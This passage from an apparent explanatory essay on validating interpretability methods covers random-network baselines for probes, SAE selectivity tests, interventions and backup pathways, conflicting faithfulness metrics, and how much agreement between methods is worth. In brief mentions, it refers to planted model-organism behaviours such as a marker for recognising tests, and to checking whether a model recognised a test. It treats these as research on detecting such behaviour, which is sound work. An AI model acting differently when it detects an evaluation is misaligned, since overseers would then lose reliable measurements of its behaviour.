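The paper applies this test to three probes, using 100 random copies of the model for each. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but they did not do significantly better than probes on random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did so only at BERT's middle layers. The third probe predicted the coordinates of places from their names in the language model Pythia 160M. For this probe, the researchers randomised the layers but kept the embeddings, the vectors that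 represent tokens before the first layer. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and random layers reduced this to about 38%. Probes on the trained model's final layers did significantly better than those on the random layers.

The information can be present even when the test fails. A word such as "terrible" reveals a review's sentiment, and a probe can still recognise the word after it passes through random layers. The test measures what training adds to the layers that are randomised, so randomising the whole model measures something different from randomising only the layers after the embeddings.

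An investigator can also use the disagreement between two methods as the score. If a gradient method and SHAP conflict as much on random copies as on the trained network, the amount of conflict is not evidence of anything the network learned. If they conflict much more on the trained network, training has probably produced some structure that the two methods treat differently.

### Use known answers

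Randomised networks show whether a method produces results when there is nothing to find, but they don't test whether it can find a property that is present. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this with sentences whose properties were known. They generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences from a set of grammar rules. Each sentence had labels for voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science). They could also control how often two labels occurred together, such as positive sentiment and science.

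The researchers trained probes and several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B, then found the SAE feature that correlated best with each concept. Probes matched the labels better than individual SAE features did, unless two concepts almost always occurred together. Most SAE features were informative about only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. A classifier typically needed about ten features to reach its best accuracy.

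These results suggest that changing one feature should affect only one concept. To check, Mueller and colleagues set the best feature for each concept to five times its maximum strength and used probes on the model's last layer to measure the effects. They defined selectivity as

selectivity = effect on the intended concept / sum of effects on the other concepts.

Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the type of SAE and the correlation between concepts. All the averages were below 1, so the side effects together were larger than the intended effect. Each side effect could still be fairly small, because the sum covers every value of the other concepts. For sentiment, there are eight such values (four domains, two voices and two tenses). If each side effect were 43% as large as the intended effect, selectivity would be 1/(8 × 0.43) = 0.29.

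A feature might affect several concepts because it interferes with other features. The researchers ruled this out by changing two features at once. The combined effect almost exactly equalled the sum of the separate effects, with at least 98% of the variance explained. A feature can therefore affect several concepts without interacting with other features.

We can't tell from the labels whether the remaining side effects are a fault of the SAEs, because the labels show which concepts a sentence contains but not how the model connects them. The model may have learned from ordinary text that scientific writing often uses the passive voice, so even a perfect "science" feature might affect voice. The pattern of side effects looked similar whether the concepts were weakly or strongly correlated in the SAEs' training data, so those correlations are probably not the main cause. But the test used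 only simple sentences and four concepts, and the changes were five times larger than any natural value.

Planting a behaviour in a model gives better evidence about what the model does, as with the marker for recognised tests, but the training used to plant it can affect the result. When Szablewski and colleagues retrained their model organisms on the same data in a different order, the interpretability tools' scores changed much less than they did between training recipes. Testing a tool on many models made with one recipe can therefore make it look more dependable than it is.

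### Intervene on the model

If two explanations still conflict, the investigator can look for an intervention for which they predict different results. Suppose one method attributes an answer to feature A and another attributes it to feature B. When the investigator deletes each feature separately, only one deletion should change the answer.

The test can fail if the model has a backup pathway, meaning another component that can produce the same answer. Deleting A may then have no effect even though the model normally uses it. Thomas McGrath and colleagues called this compensation the hydra effect. Deleting combinations of components can expose the backup, but 20 components have more than a million combinations.

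Deleting features can also seem harmless simply because the model prefers the correct answer by a wide margin. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained an SAE on GPT-2 Small and found features that were much more active when a particular name was the correct answer. Deleting 15 of them at once left the model correct on 98% of prompts. Backup pathways could explain this, but so could the model's margin. It preferred the correct name by an average of 3.73 logits, and deleting a single feature reduced that margin by about 0.7. Measuring the change in logits therefore reveals effects that accuracy can miss.

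Among the features Munigety tested, the more selective ones tended to have less effect when deleted (a correlation of −0.56), though he tested so few that this is only a rough estimate. When he reworded the prompts, the features were still active in the expected places, but deleting them had much less effect. Investigators should therefore repeat an intervention on reworded inputs before treating its result as a fact about the model.

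Interventions can also put a model in a state it never enters on its own, as the patching experiments on GPT-2 showed. Deleting inputs causes a similar problem, because the output may drop because the altered input is unusual rather than because the missing part was important. Sarpong and Commey describe a remedy called ROAR (remove and retrain), which deletes the top-ranked features from the data and trains a new model on what remains. The new model has been trained on inputs with these gaps, but it may rely on different features than the original did. ROAR is therefore better for comparing attribution methods in general than for testing one explanation of one model.

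### When measures of faithfulness disagree

Researchers often condense such interventions into a single faithfulness score, but scores from different metrics can conflict as well. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* reported such conflicts in 2023 for explanations of models that classify tabular data. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two metrics to written explanations of answers to commonsense questions. Each metric classified an explanation as faithful or unfaithful. Averaged over four language models, the metrics disagreed on 48% of the explanations, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

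A small example shows how this can happen when every measurement is exact. Suppose a model estimates the probability that a review is positive as

0.1 + 0.4 (if the review contains "excellent" or "superb") + 0.3 (if it contains "recommend").

Two common metrics test an explanation that picks out one important word. Sufficiency measures how far the model's output falls when only that word remains, so a smaller drop is better. Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls when that word is removed, so a larger drop is better.

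| Explanation | Output with only this word | Sufficiency | Output without this word | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "excellent" | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| "recommend" | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Sufficiency favours "excellent" and comprehensiveness favours "recommend". The word "excellent" does more on its own, but "superb" replaces it completely when it is gone.

A third metric, infidelity, tests the scores for all the words. It is the average squared difference between the change in output that the scores predict and the change that occurs. The deletion scores for "excellent", "superb" and "recommend" are (0, 0, 0.3), and the Shapley values are (0.2, 0.2, 0.3). If the test removes one word at a time, deletion scores have an infidelity of 0 and Shapley values about 0.027. If it removes "excellent" and "superb" together, the order reverses, with deletion scores at 0.16 and Shapley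 values at 0.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that any two of these three metrics can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They attribute such conflicts to three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good result for each comparison, and how to combine the results. In their view, requiring faithfulness in general does not settle these choices, so researchers have to justify them by what the explanation is for.

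American lenders that refuse credit must send a notice stating the principal reasons for the decision. In a case study, Shanklin and colleagues examined one bank's proposed procedure, which uses Baseline Shapley values to select those reasons. The legal setting justified some of the choices in the procedure but left others open, and the mathematical properties of Shapley values were not enough to settle them.

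One way to evaluate the metrics themselves is to use pairs of explanations where the more faithful one is already known. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines a metric's diagnosticity as

diagnosticity = P(the metric prefers *u* to *v*, given that *u* is more faithful than *v*).

It is hard to find pairs of explanations in which one is known to be less faithful than the other. Researchers have used random explanations as the less faithful ones, but a metric that scores a random explanation lower may still fail to rank two plausible ones. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting several kinds of evidence, including stability, completeness and the effects of interventions, even when some of it is unfavourable. They acknowledge that the thresholds for success may lack a theoretical basis.

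In the review example, interventions also show that the conflict between deletion scores and Shapley values comes from the model. Removing either "excellent" or "superb" alone changes nothing, so each word would need a score of 0 to predict those removals correctly. But removing both lowers the output by 0.4, so the two scores would also have to add up to 0.4. No list of one score per word can satisfy both conditions.

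### Calculate what agreement is worth

After these tests, the investigator may have two methods that answer the same yes-or-no question, such as whether a model recognised a test. Suppose each is right 70% of the time, and "yes" and "no" were equally likely beforehand. If their errors are independent, both are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. When they agree, the chance that they are right is

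0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 84%.

If the two methods always make the same mistakes, they always agree, so the second adds no evidence and the chance that they are right stays at 70%.

Most pairs of methods probably fall somewhere in between. If *e* is the probability that both are wrong, the probability that both are right is 0.4 + *e*, so the confidence after agreement is

(0.4 + e) / (0.4 + 2e).

| Probability that both are wrong | Confidence when they agree |
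|---|---|
| 9% (independent errors) | 84% |
| 15% | 79% |
| 20% | 75% |
| 30% (identical errors) | 70% |

Disagreement between two equally accurate methods leaves the odds even, but this changes if one method is better. Suppose the methods are right 90% and 60% of the time and their errors are independent. The better method alone is right with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and the weaker method alone with probability 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. When they disagree, the better method is therefore right in

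0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06) ≈ 86%

of cases. The conflict lowers confidence in the better method only slightly, from 90% to 86%. Treating the two answers as equally credible would be a mistake.

Shared errors have the opposite effect on disagreement. If the weaker method is wrong every time the better one is, the better method must be right whenever they disagree.

These calculations assume that each method is equally accurate when the true answer is "yes" and when it is "no". The prior odds also matter a great deal. If only one model in ten has the property, two independent methods with 70% accuracy that both answer "yes" are right in only

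(0.1 × 0.49) / (0.1 × 0.49 + 0.9 × 0.09) ≈ 38%

of cases.

An investigator can estimate shared errors by testing both methods on cases with known answers. In 200 cases, two independent methods with 70% accuracy would both be wrong about 18 times. If they are both wrong 40 times, *e* is about 20%, and the methods are right 75% of the time when they agree, instead of 84%. These estimates apply to the real model only if the methods fail on it about as often, and on the same kinds of case, as they did in the test.
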